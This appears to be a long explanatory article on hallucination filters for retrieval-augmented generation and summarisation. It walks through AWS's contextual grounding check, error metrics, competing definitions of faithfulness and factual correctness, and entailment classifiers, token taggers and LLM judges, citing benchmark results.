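# Hallucination filters for retrieval-augmented generation and summarisation: how much they remove and what they miss

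## What a hallucination filter does and how its errors are counted

A hallucination filter is software that compares a language model's response with the source text the model was given, and blocks, flags or edits the response when the source does not appear to support it. Researchers define hallucination in several ways, but here it means content in the response that the source contradicts or does not support. Companies use these filters mainly for retrieval-augmented generation and summarisation, since both provide a definite text to check against. Vendors often describe the result with a single figure. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched its filter in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), claiming that it filters "over 75%" of hallucinated responses.

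### Why a model strays from a source it has in front of it

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a language model documents to read before it answers. Without them, the model relies on its parameters, the numbers set during training, which don't contain a company's private files or last week's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) named the method and combined the model's parameters with a collection of documents that developers can replace when the facts change. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. An embedding model first turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and the system stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, retrieves the few documents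 that match best, called the source, and gives them to the language model with the question so that it can write the response.

Summarisation condenses a document into a shorter text that keeps what matters, and it needs no retrieval because the user supplies the document. A program can do this by copying out sentences, but language models mostly write new ones, which may state things the document does not. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers rated human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries led on informativeness and on faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. The models did better on fluency, but fluent text gives readers no hint of where the errors are.

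In RAG, the most obvious cause of hallucination is a source that lacks the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a semantic search always returns its best matches, even when nothing in the index answers the question. For example, a search for the birth year of the director of *Parasite* may return one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another about a prize the film won, with no birth year in either. Chen and colleagues told twelve fairly small models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 such questions. Better retrieval would not prevent every wrong answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that even when the passages did contain the answer, models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they declined to give one.

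Models can also misreport a source when it conflicts with what they learned in training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on their training for well-known facts and follow the retrieved text when they are less confident. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models learn in training in one and conflicted with it in the other. Every model tested summarised the conflicting documents faithfully less often than the agreeing ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap and summarised only 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully. Some summaries stated the opposite of the source without comment. Zahraei and colleagues built these documents to provoke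 a conflict, so the rates do not apply to ordinary company files. They also distinguish this behaviour from hallucination because the model alters the source's content instead of inventing new content, but a filter should still catch a summary that reverses its source.

### One filter, step by step

AWS's filter, the contextual grounding check, takes the source, the user's query and the model's response as inputs. It runs after the model writes the response and before the user sees it. According to AWS's current user guide, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check returns two scores. The grounding score reflects whether the response is accurate according to the source, and any information not in the source counts against it. The relevance score reflects whether the response answers the query. The developer sets a threshold for each score, from 0 to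 0.99 (a threshold of 1 would block everything), and a response that falls below either threshold triggers an action. Usually the filter replaces the response with a fixed message, but the developer can choose to let the response through and only record the detection. The detector is the part that produces the scores, and the filter is the detector together with a threshold and an action.

In AWS's launch example, the source is five lines about bank fees. Opening a checking account is free, and keeping one costs $10 a month. International transfers carry a 1% charge, and domestic transfers are free. The charge for paying a credit card bill late is 23.99%. The grounding threshold is 0.85 and the relevance threshold is 0.5.

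The first question is about the fees for a checking account. A good answer lists the monthly fee and the transfer charges, and the model's response clears both thresholds and reaches the user. The second question is about the transaction charge on a credit card, but the source gives only the late-payment charge, 23.99%. AWS's sample answer in the guide gives that figure as the transaction charge. The answer is on topic but wrong, so its grounding score falls below 0.85 and the filter blocks it.

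The third question asks about transaction charges for using a checking account, and the model replies with the monthly fee. The response is grounded, because the source states that fee, but it doesn't answer the question. Its relevance score is below 0.5, and the filter blocks it too.

So on the third question the filter blocked a response that was true to its source and contained no hallucination. Blocking it was probably sensible, since the customer asked about transaction charges and the response gave a monthly fee, even though the source had the answer (1% on international transfers, nothing on domestic ones). But AWS's guide says that, with both thresholds at 0.7, responses that score lower on either measure "will be detected as hallucinations and blocked". Counting every blocked response as a hallucination removed will therefore include some accurate answers to the wrong question.

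The grounding check can also block a true response, because it measures faithfulness to the source rather than factual correctness. In the walk-through *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, Amazon employee Gupta (2024) used an extract from Amazon's 2023 shareholder letter as the source and asked what the company was doing in quantum computing. The model answered with information about Amazon Braket, Amazon's quantum computing service. The extract contained nothing on the subject, so the response scored 0.01 for grounding and the filter blocked it, although Braket exists and the answer may have been correct.

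A score of 0.01 is an easy case, but the outcome for a response with a middling score depends on the developer's threshold. Each detector also has its own scale, so there is no reason to expect 0.5 to mean the same thing on two of them. AWS offers two versions of its check, one that lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing and one that tolerates them. The same response can score differently in each, so AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds if they switch. Vectara, which sells a competing detector and publishes a leaderboard of hallucination rates, scores each summary from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

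### The four outcomes

Whatever the scale, each decision ends in one of four ways. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 responses, of which 100 contain a hallucination (the counts are invented):

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated response | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| Sound response | 90 (false alarm) | 810 (rightly passed) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

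The standard measures all come from these cells:

- The base rate is the share of responses that are hallucinated before any filtering: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- Recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the filter flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are hallucinated: 80 / 170 = 47%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound responses that the filter flags: 90 / 900 = 10%.
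- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.59.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. This filter flags only one sound response in ten, yet more than half of the responses it flags are sound, because sound responses outnumber hallucinated ones nine to one. Accuracy is also unhelpful here, since the filter is right 890 times out of 1,000 and a filter that never flagged anything would be right 900 times. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the 810 sound responses that the filter correctly passed. However, it gives a missed hallucination the same weight as a false alarm, which few banks or hospitals would do.

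Real counts show how much depends on the base rate. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a detector on the 2,700 test responses of RAGTruth, a benchmark in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The detector caught 740 hallucinated responses, missed 203, flagged 176 sound ones and passed 1,581. That is a recall of 78.5% and a false-positive rate of 10.0%, almost exactly the invented filter. But precision is 80.8% instead of 47%, and F1 is 0.80 instead of 0.59. The detector is no better. Its test set is just richer in errors, with hallucinations in 35% of the responses against 10% in the table. (This was also the best of five training runs, one of which failed outright.)

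Base rates in use can be much lower than 35%. When Gemini 3 Pro was new, Vectara put its hallucination rate in summaries at 13.6%, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best model on the leaderboard. These rates come from Vectara's own detector, so any misses or false alarms affect them.

### Responses, claims and spans

The counts so far treat each response as a whole. A detector can also give a verdict on each claim, a single factual statement that can be checked by itself, or on each span, the exact run of words that the source does not support. One response that Mulakkayala and colleagues examined contained the claim that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. A claim-level verdict marks the whole statement as unsupported, while a span-level verdict can mark only the date.

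The choice of unit greatly changes the figures. Suppose a 120-word summary makes ten claims and contains one error, the four-word date "on 1 March 2026", which the document contradicts. The detector marks two of those four words and six words in another claim that is correct.

| | Whole response | Claims | Words in spans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units checked | 1 | 10 | 120 |
| Hallucinated units | 1 | 1 | 4 |
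| Rightly flagged | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrongly flagged | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Base rate | 100% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| False-positive rate | undefined | 11% | 5.2% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The false-positive rate in the first column is undefined because there is no sound response to flag. The text and the detector are the same across the columns, yet F1 ranges from perfect to poor. A report can describe the same summary as "100% hallucinated" or "90% faithful". The second kind of figure is common. For example, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes RAGAS, an evaluation method for RAG, as scoring a response by the share of its statements that the context supports.

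Span-level scoring measures how much the text a detector marks overlaps with the text annotators marked. *SOPO* (2026) defines precision as |S ∩ D| / |D| and recall as |S ∩ D| / |S|, where S is the set of character positions the annotators marked and D is the set the detector marked. A detector therefore loses points for a boundary that is a few words off, even when it has found the right error. In sentence-level scoring, marking any part of the right sentence is enough. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, scored one detector, a prompted GPT-5-mini, both ways across six tasks. Its F1 was 0.498 by span and 0.691 by sentence.

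The same gap appears in base rates. Hallucinations occur in 35% of RAGTruth's test responses, but Huang and Lane count only about 3% to 4% of the benchmark's words as hallucinated, depending on the task. Mulakkayala and colleagues' detector flagged 916 responses, 81% of which were hallucinated according to the annotators. Of the 6,921 claims in the flagged responses that could be matched to the annotations, 1,206 (17%) were unsupported.

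Those claims also show the effect of moving a threshold. Mulakkayala and colleagues had a second model estimate how likely the source was to support each claim, and flagged every claim that scored below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, the model caught 952 of the 1,206 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 1,098 supported ones. Raising the threshold to 0.90 caught another 146 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged another 1,119 supported ones. Recall rose from 79% to 91%, and precision fell from 46% to 33%.

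A system that checks small units also needs a rule for classifying the whole response. The simplest, which *InterpDetect* (2025) uses, is to call a response hallucinated if any span in it is. Under this rule, if a detector wrongly flags a share f of sound claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a sound response of n claims with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a false-positive rate of 5% per claim, it would flag 40% of sound responses with ten claims and 64% of those with twenty. Real mistakes probably cluster in certain responses, which would lower these figures somewhat, but the detector will still wrongly flag long responses more often than short ones.

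## What counts as a hallucination when there is a source text

After choosing a unit for counting errors, researchers still have to decide which statements are errors. They disagree about this even when they have the source text, mainly because a model can add a statement that is correct but not in the source.

### Contradicted and unsupported content

The standard division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues. They studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and called a summary hallucinated if the article did not support some run of words in it. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the source, while extrinsic hallucinations add material from outside it. One of the articles was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, with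 Sadiq Khan as his likely Labour rival. A model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because it joins a name and an office from the article in a way the article does not support. Another model dated the election to 2016, which is correct but still extrinsic because the article never mentions that year.

Researchers now usually classify hallucinations by their logical relation to the source instead. Content is contradicted if it conflicts with the source, and unsupported if the source does not state it, imply it or rule it out. *RT4CHART* (Yu, 2026), for example, labels each claim in a response as entailed, contradicted or baseless. Many papers keep the old names for the new categories, although the old and new definitions don't quite match. Maynez and colleagues' example of an intrinsic hallucination would now count as unsupported, because they say only that the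 article does not confirm that Khan had been mayor.

Their annotators read five summaries of each of 500 articles, four by models and one by the journalist who wrote the article. Between 73% and 79% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination, usually an extrinsic one. By the same rule, 77% of the journalists' summaries did too. The journalists had written their summaries as introductions to the articles, and often included true information that the rest of the article did not repeat.

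The annotators then checked the models' hallucinated summaries against the article, Wikipedia and web searches, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues did not check the journalists' summaries, which they presumed to be true. The label "hallucination" therefore covered any unsupported statement, although those written by 2020 models were probably false and those written by journalists were probably true.

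### Faithfulness and factual correctness

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. The answer about Amazon Braket that AWS's filter blocked was unfaithful because it had no support in its source, but it may have been true. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A response that repeats this claim is faithful even though the claim is wrong, and one that calls water odourless is correct but unfaithful.

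Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two standards as rules. Each rule checks an answer a against a reference text R and returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

Faithfulness: y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]

Factual correctness: y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

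The sign ∃ means "there is", ⊨ means "supports", ⊭ means "does not support", and ¬, ∨ and ∧ mean "not", "or" and "and". Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if it contains a claim c that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, an answer is hallucinated if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a claim that is specific enough to verify and is not true.

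The two rules agree on most answers. If the question is the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", both pass "Paris" and flag "Lyon". Both also flag "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is neither in the reference nor true. They disagree when an answer adds something true that is missing from the reference. Asked which city the River Yarra flows through, one model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reference was just "Melbourne", so the answer is a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but not under the factual-correctness rule.

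Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the definition of hallucination matters by having three small open models each answer 300 questions from three public datasets. A human annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness and found 401 hallucinated and 499 correct. Seven LLM judges (general language models prompted to give a verdict) then labelled the same answers twice, once with a prompt stating the faithfulness rule and once with a prompt stating the factual-correctness rule. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers under the faithfulness prompt but only 76 under the factual-correctness prompt. It also missed more of the 401 hallucinated answers under the factual-correctness prompt, 47 compared with 4.

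Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, flagged only 84 of the sound answers under the faithfulness prompt. It probably accepted many true claims that weren't in the source, even though the prompt told it to use no outside knowledge. This brought its labels close to the human ones, but it would be a fault in a filter meant to check only against the source, so a developer can't assume that a judge applies the definition in its prompt.

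Valjakka and colleagues also tested directly whether additions caused the false alarms. They took answers that two annotators had both labelled sound and had another model delete everything except the core answer, which cut the average length from 48 words to 16. After a human check of the deletions, 138 pairs remained. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%), so additions explain more than half of this judge's false alarms.

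These are false alarms only if the standard is factual correctness. Under the faithfulness rule, GPT-5-mini was right to flag an answer that went beyond its reference, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the intended target for RAG and summarisation. The experiment also used open-domain questions, which models answer from memory, and its references are short answers that were not written to cover the subject fully. A retrieved passage supports far more statements than the word "Melbourne" does, so the 52.9% is little guide to how often a RAG filter would flag a true statement. But a RAG response can also contain true additions, which count as hallucinations under the faithfulness rule and not under factual correctness.

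### One response, three counts

Suppose a tourist leaflet is the source, and that it contains a misprint (the leaflet and the response are invented):

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. It is 330 metres tall and has three levels open to visitors.

The tower actually opened in 1889. A model summarises the leaflet:

> The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened in 1899. Gustave Eiffel's company built it. It is 330 metres tall and has four levels open to visitors.

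At least three existing definitions of hallucination could apply. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) separates a "grounding violation", where the system answers without support from its documents, from a "factual hallucination", where the answer is wrong. *RAGChecker* (2024), a framework for evaluating RAG systems, counts a claim as a hallucination only if it is both unsupported and incorrect. *RAG Hallucination*, a test from LatticeFlow, which sells an evaluation platform, uses the same definition as *RAGChecker*.

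| Claim | Supported by the leaflet | True | Unsupported | Wrong | Unsupported and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is in Paris | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It opened in 1899 | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eiffel's company built it | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It is 330 metres tall | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It has four visitor levels | No | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hallucinations | | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

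The same five claims contain three, two or one hallucinations, depending on the definition. Under RAGChecker's metrics, the response is 40% faithful and 20% hallucinated. The other 40% is "self-knowledge", meaning correct claims that the model supplied from its training. The misprinted date counts towards "noise sensitivity", which covers incorrect claims that the retrieved text supports.

The choice of definition can also change whether the response as a whole counts as hallucinated. If the model had written "three levels", the response would contain no hallucination by RAGChecker's definition, despite giving the wrong opening year. It would still be hallucinated by either of the other definitions, but for different reasons.

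RAGChecker's lower count depends on a good reference answer, because it counts a claim as correct only if the reference answer contains it. If the reference answer gave only the tower's opening year, height and number of levels, the location and the builder would count as incorrect and the total would go back up to three. This is the short-reference problem that Valjakka and colleagues describe. In live use there is usually no reference answer, and a filter that has only the leaflet can't distinguish the correct claim, Paris, from the wrong one, 1899.

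### The dispute over true additions

Benchmark makers have had to decide how to treat claims like "in Paris". *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts them as hallucinations, for example when a response names a local officer whom the source doesn't name. It also labels unsupported text that may be true as "implicit_true", so that users of the benchmark can exclude it. The label applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans, or 13.5%. The share is 29% in question answering and 8% in summarisation, so the decision matters much more for question answering.

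The mark does not mean that anyone confirmed the addition. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) quotes the label on a response explaining how to make sesame milk. The label reads "This might be correct", but the text is counted as a hallucination because the passages don't directly state the method.

Bao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara or with it, use more categories. A span is "questionable" if people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination. It is "benign" if it is clearly a hallucination but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. Everything else is "unwanted", whether the source contradicts it or it is both unsupported and untrue. Each summary takes the label of its worst span. The hallucination rate then depends on how many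 of the categories count:

| Model | Unwanted only | With questionable | With benign too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |

These rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which existing detectors disagreed, and the models are from 2024. The models' ranking depends on whether benign content counts as hallucination. GPT-4o has the lowest rate of the ten models tested if only unwanted content counts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo has a lower rate if benign content counts too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place to joint seventh, because in 21% of its summaries the worst problem was a benign addition. A strict filter would block those summaries, though many readers would see no reason to.

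The case for counting every unsupported statement as a hallucination is strongest when the documents are the authoritative record. An insurance policy determines what the insurer covers, and a statement that is true of most policies may be false of this one. The model's training doesn't help with a private document, and *Why RAGs Hallucinate* argues that this is when ungrounded answers become dangerous. Answering from memory instead of the document does no harm when the memory is right, and an accuracy test won't detect it, but the same habit produces a confident fabrication when the model doesn't know the answer. Niu and colleagues add that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date, and that developers of RAG applications usually tell models not to state facts without support.

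A source-only check is also easy to audit, because a reviewer can read the passage and see whether it supports the claim. Two reviewers may still disagree about what the passage implies, but they are reading the same text and don't have to decide which websites to trust.

However, readers often want more than the source contains. Maynez and colleagues point out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and that people draw on background knowledge when they summarise. They concluded that hallucinations are acceptable if they improve a summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. Deleting "in Paris" from the summary of the leaflet would make it more faithful but slightly less useful. LatticeFlow also accepts that correct claims from the model's training may be acceptable, and uses the word hallucination only for claims that mislead the user.

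The finding that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong supports the strict view, but it is from 2020. Models have learned a great deal since, and a larger share of their additions is probably true now. However, a filter can't tell which additions are true from the source alone. It has to consult something else, and if that is the detector's own training, the filter is checking one model's memory against another's. The strict view therefore seems better for names, dates and amounts, particularly from private records. It is harder to defend for common background that any reader could supply.

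### Inference, paraphrase and omission

A paraphrase that keeps the meaning is not a hallucination under either view, but people disagree about when the meaning is kept. Bao and colleagues label the change from "last August" to "the August of last year" questionable, presumably because "last August", written in October, could mean the August two months earlier. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, the source is about a law against registering "disparaging" trademarks and the response replaces that word with "disqualified", which they class as a subtle conflict.

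Rounding is similar. If a train was 2 hours 45 minutes late, a summary might say it was "almost 3 hours" late, which Bao and colleagues also call questionable. The source implies the rounded figure, so even a strict reader could accept it. It is accurate enough for a news summary, but not for a refund claim that depends on the minutes.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether inferences from the source count as hallucinations. Suppose a passage reports that 23% of a university's students are minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations, and the summary says that the student body is diverse. For Maynez and colleagues, nothing that a reader can infer from the document is a hallucination. Bao and colleagues, who give this example, call it a benign hallucination because the passage does not assess diversity. Niu and colleagues classify "inferred details, insights,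 or sentiments" as subtle baseless information, which would make it an ordinary hallucination. Yet their prompts for detectors exempt information inferred from the source, so a detector could follow its prompt and still be scored as wrong against their labels.

The line between benign and unwanted hallucinations can be hard to follow. One of Bao and colleagues' passages says that, as of 22 February 2020, there were 77,984 confirmed cases in China and more than two dozen other countries. When a summary called them cases of "the disease", the annotators labelled this unwanted because the passage never says the cases are of a disease. But when another summary called *Finding Dory* a film, they labelled it benign because the passage mentioned its director and screenplay. For a reader who remembers the COVID-19 outbreak, the first inference is at least as safe as the second.

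Dropping a qualifier turns a report of a belief, an estimate or a possibility into a plain fact. Bao and colleagues give the example of "The Earth was believed flat" becoming "The Earth was flat", which counts as a hallucination under both views. The two views give different results if the stronger statement happens to be true. Suppose a trial report says that a drug may reduce the risk of stroke, and the response says that it does. The source doesn't support this, so the strict rule flags it. A rule based on truth would pass it if later trials had confirmed the effect, although the response would still overstate the certainty expressed in the trial report.

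Neither rule catches a misleading omission. In AWS's example of bank fees, opening a checking account is free and keeping one costs $10 a month. If a customer asks what the account costs and the model replies only that opening one is free, every claim in the response is true and supported by the source. Both of Valjakka and colleagues' rules apply only to claims that the answer makes, so they miss the omitted monthly fee. RAGChecker measures omissions with a different calculation, the share of claims in a reference answer that the response includes. A filter would need information about what a complete answer includes before it could do the same.

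### When the source is wrong or incomplete

A source-only filter will pass an error that the model copied correctly from the source. With the passage about water, it flags the true statement that water is odourless and passes the false one that it smells. The factual-correctness rule may do no better, because it also flags any claim that the reference contradicts, including the true statement. Whether it catches the false one depends on who decides what is true. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators checked the reference first and looked elsewhere only if it did not settle the matter, so they would pass a false statement copied from a clear but mistaken reference.

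Letting the model correct its source is also risky. Bao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a passage about the drummer of Rage Against the Machine that ended with a sentence about Rage, a German heavy metal band. The model confused the two bands and wrote that the passage was mistaken, although it was right about both. Correcting an error in a company's documents is safer than relying on a model to catch it, but until the error is corrected, a filter will label output that repeats it as faithful.

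Documents can also disagree. *SoK* (2026), a review of RAG systems that can take several steps to answer a question, lists conflicting documents among the reasons that models hallucinate despite retrieval. Suppose an old web page gives a monthly fee of $10, a newer one gives $12, and the response says $10. Under a literal reading of the faithfulness rule, the response passes because one page supports it. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is flagged because the other page contradicts it. The factual-correctness rule is usually the more lenient of the two, but here it is stricter. Each rule would give the same verdict if the response said $12, so neither helps to pick the current fee.

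The user's question can be another source of false information. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats a hallucination as a departure from a chosen reference world, so the evaluator must specify what the response should agree with. In one of its examples, a user says that Freedonia is on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country with no real capital. The model names a capital and puts it on the eastern coast. Neither the question nor the document supports the invented capital. The location agrees with the question but conflicts with the document, so an evaluator who counted the question as part of the source would have to decide which of the two takes precedence.

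Missing information causes a different problem. Niu and colleagues had models describe restaurants from structured data in which some fields were empty. The models often treated an empty field as "no" and wrote, in effect, that a restaurant lacked something when the data left this unknown. Niu and colleagues count this as a hallucination and mark it separately. It accounts for 1,642 spans, or 11.5% of the total, and for 209 of GPT-4's 354 hallucinated spans in this task. If empty fields had meant "no" in this database, the same GPT-4 text would have contained fewer than half as many errors.

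In multi-step systems, the source may itself be a model's output. *SoK* describes how a hallucinated claim from an early step can become context for later ones, where it spreads and gains apparent support. A filter that checks only the final response against that context would pass the claim as faithful.

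## How detectors decide whether a response is supported

To apply the faithfulness rule, a detector must determine whether the source supports a claim. Most detectors compare the response with the source directly, using either a small model trained for the task or a general language model. Others use indirect evidence from the generator, the model that wrote the response. They check whether it gives the same answer when asked again, or they measure its internal activity.

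### Entailment classifiers

Entailment classifiers adapt an older task called natural language inference, or NLI. A model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In hallucination detection, the source is the premise, and the response or a single claim from it is the hypothesis.

Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), is of this type. Vectara built the first version from DeBERTa, a small language model, by training it on NLI data and then on pairs of texts labelled for factual consistency. A later version, HHEM-2.1-Open, inserts the source and the response into a fixed prompt and returns one score, from 0 for no support to 1 for full support. Vectara gives these examples, among others:

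| Source | Response | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of France is Berlin. | The capital of France is Paris. | 0.011 |
| I am in California | I am in United States. | 0.647 |
| I am in United States | I am in California. | 0.129 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny. | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. | 0.054 |

The response about Paris is true but scores close to zero, as the faithfulness rule requires. The fact that California is in the United States is not in the California source, so the classifier must have learned it in training. Both texts in the Wahlberg pair contain the same words, so counting shared words can't explain the low score.

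A score from HHEM-2.1-Open, the open version of Vectara's detector, can't be read as the probability that a summary is free of hallucinations, although Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation* says that a score of 0.95 suggests a 95% likelihood. In *Hallucination Detection*, Vectara's comparison of its own models, HHEM-2.1-Open gave hallucinated RAGTruth summaries a median score of at least 0.643 at every source length, so more than half of them passed Vectara's usual threshold of 0.5. The commercial version, HHEM-2.3, gave them median scores of at most 0.063.

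A single score for the whole response can also hide an error in one part of it. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) found that HHEM caught 67.2% of the hallucinated short answers in a benchmark of mostly synthetic errors, but only 32.2% of the hallucinated summaries. Their explanation is that most sentences in a hallucinated summary are correct, which keeps the overall score high.

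Long sources cause a separate problem. The first HHEM could take only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the source and the response together. HHEM-2.1-Open has no fixed limit, but its underlying model, Google's T5, was trained mostly on short texts. On summaries of interviews, HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of sound responses passed) was 71.6% for transcripts under 4,608 characters and 62.6% for longer ones. HHEM-2.3 scored about 78% on both groups. But on summaries of council meetings, both versions did better with the longer transcripts, so length isn't the only factor.

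The usual remedy is to cut the source into chunks. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, use chunks of about 400 tokens or 500 words, depending on the model. They score each sentence c of the response against every chunk D₁, D₂, … and keep the highest score:

score(c) = maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c)

M is the classifier, and a sentence counts as supported if its highest score is above 0.5. AlignScore, an earlier classifier, uses the same rule with chunks of about 350 words. SummaC-ZS, another classifier, also takes the highest score for each sentence but then averages those scores to score the summary.

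Taking the maximum score across chunks assumes that one chunk contains all the evidence for a sentence. If the evidence is spread over two chunks, neither supports the sentence on its own, and the detector raises a false alarm. With longer sources, the detector is more likely to miss an unsupported sentence, because there are more chunks that the classifier could wrongly judge to support it.

MiniCheck also checks each sentence separately, so it would check "He resigned in May" without the earlier sentence that names him. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to stand alone. This didn't improve results on their benchmark, but they expect it to matter for more complex responses.

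One sentence may contain several facts. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the interview disagreed only about labour and accepted the point about weather. To train a classifier on such cases, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact followed only from two sentences combined. They then had it write a version of each document without one of the two sentences. This version looked much the same but usually no longer supported the claim.

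The best MiniCheck model averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and checking the whole test set cost $0.24 instead of $107. But it returns only a verdict of supported or unsupported, so it doesn't distinguish content that contradicts the source from content that merely lacks support. It also gives no reason for the verdict, so a reviewer has to find the faulty detail.

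### Token taggers

A token tagger marks the faulty words in a response. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trained one on RAGTruth, using the annotators' marked spans as labels. In one training example, the source says that the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%. The response says "highest 75%", and the annotators marked those two words.

LettuceDetect takes the source, question and response as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. It computes the probability that each response token is hallucinated and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into spans. It handles 30 to 60 responses a second on one GPU. If the input fits within the limit, LettuceDetect processes the whole source at once, so it can in principle combine evidence from distant passages. The longest RAGTruth example has 2,632 tokens, so the benchmark doesn't test inputs that exceed the limit.

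The output doesn't show which source passage conflicts with the marked words, or whether any does, because Kovács and Recski merged all of RAGTruth's error types into a single label. The tagger also learned RAGTruth's labelling conventions, which count true statements as hallucinations if they aren't in the source, along with statements that treat an empty field as "no". A company that disagrees with these conventions would have to retrain the tagger. The tagger can't detect misleading omissions, because they leave no words to mark.

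### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives instructions, the source and the response, and writes a verdict, often with reasons. It needs no special training, and the developer can define hallucination in the prompt. Depending on the prompt, the judge gives a verdict on each claim in a list or one verdict on the whole response. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that checking claim by claim did not make GPT-4o more accurate. Its balanced accuracy over four datasets averaged 73.0% with a claim-by-claim prompt and 77.4% with the best whole-summary prompt.

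Training a judge can matter more than its size. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for running several families of detector on the same inputs, compared judges by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 0.761 when prompted without training and 0.935 after training on labelled examples. GPT-5.4-mini, also prompted without training, scored 0.888. Some of Qwen's gain probably comes from learning how RAGTruth's annotators label responses, and that part may not carry over to another company's documents.

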